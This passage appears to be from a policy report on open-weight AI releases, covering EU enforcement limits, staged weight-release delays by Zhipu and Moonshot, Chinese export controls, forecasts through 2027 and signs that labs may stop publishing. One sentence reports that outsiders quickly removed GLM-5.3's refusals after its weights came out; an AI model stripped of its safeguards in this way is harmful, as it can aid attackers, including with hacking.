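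The Commission may also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. A developer might avoid the rules by leaving Europe out of its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not give companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. This limits what European businesses can legally do but does not stop a European criminal from obtaining the files.

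### Whether short delays help

Developers could reduce the risk without closing their models by waiting before they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish green-zone models in full, offer hosted access to yellow-zone models or approve individual users first, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, though its developer, Zhipu, helped write the framework.

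Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, citing safety, and its partners' tests fit that explanation. During that time it also sold the model through its API and subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month. The delay therefore served both safety and sales, but it improved safety only slightly. Outsiders soon removed the model's refusals, and the partners had little time to find flaws, let alone get them repaired, whereas defenders had months with Mythos Preview.

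Moonshot's 12-day wait before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro looks more like a sales period than a safety precaution. Willison's account of the launch mentions no safety reason for the wait, and customers could buy access immediately. Moonshot did cut hacking data as a safety measure, but that did not require a delay after launch.

A delay improves safety only if the developer uses it to learn something and is willing to extend it. Both companies announced roughly when they would publish and then kept to the schedule. That could mean their checks found nothing serious, or that no finding would have changed the date. Outsiders could tell the difference if developers said in advance which test results would stop a release.

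Longer delays could give defenders useful time. If Moonshot had waited 90 days instead of 12, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag when the weights came out would have been 142 days instead of 64. Moonshot would also have earned money for longer before rival hosts could sell the model. But customers who wanted the weights might have gone to a competitor that published sooner, so a company has little reason to wait three months if its competitors don't. A rule that applied to all Chinese developers would remove that problem, and China could possibly enforce it through its export registration.

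### Forecasts made in 2026

Most forecasts concern China, because its companies publish the strongest open models. Shen (2026) reported on 8 July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that policy analysts thought China might soon change its rules. They were partly right. The Ministry of Commerce proposed its controls three months later, but they were mild towards open releases.

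Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, also from July, predicted that Chinese open models would not disappear but advised readers not to count on every future release. Beijing was then considering options that ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China. The October proposal was closer to registration, but nothing since has ruled out keeping the best models in the country.

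In August Webster considered what might change Beijing's mind. Webster doubted that political dissent would, because the authorities already monitor how people in China go online and reach large audiences, and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible cause. At the time, the latest official tests had rated Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking. The release of GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks later weakened that reassurance, but Beijing still allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

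Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 23 October 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Continued supply depends on China gaining more from foreign users than it fears losing to foreign attackers.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which open models catch up after each jump. That cycle will continue only if the companies that catch up also publish their models, and they may choose not to.

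| Outcome through 2027 | How likely it looks | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies still publish weights | Very likely | Joint action by several governments |
| Leading Chinese developers still publish their strongest models | More likely than not | An order from Beijing, or one company pulling well ahead of the others |
| The lag usually stays below six months | Uncertain | Two or three companies closing their models, or a large advance by a closed lab |

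These are rough judgments. The first outcome is the safest prediction because it would be wrong only if many companies in different countries stopped publishing. The second depends on a handful of companies that answer to one government. The third needs those companies to publish quickly as well as openly.

### Signs of a reversal

Companies may never announce that they have stopped publishing their best models. Several changes would show it earlier:

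- Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek launches its strongest model as a hosted service and gives no date for the weights. If others followed within a few months, this would be the clearest sign.
- The wait between hosted launch and published weights grows from two weeks to several months, without any account of what the developer is testing.
- Companies publish small models on time but keep the large ones they distilled them from, as Meta did with Glimmer.
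- Beijing refuses to register a model, or its final export rules drop the simpler licensing for open-source releases.
- Nobody publishes a model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro by late February 2027. The lag would then pass 175 days, the longest at release for any of the five models Raschka compared.

A single missed release would be weak evidence that a company has stopped publishing its strongest models, since training runs fail and companies change their schedules. A price rise would also be weak evidence, because DeepSeek raised its prices in August and kept publishing.
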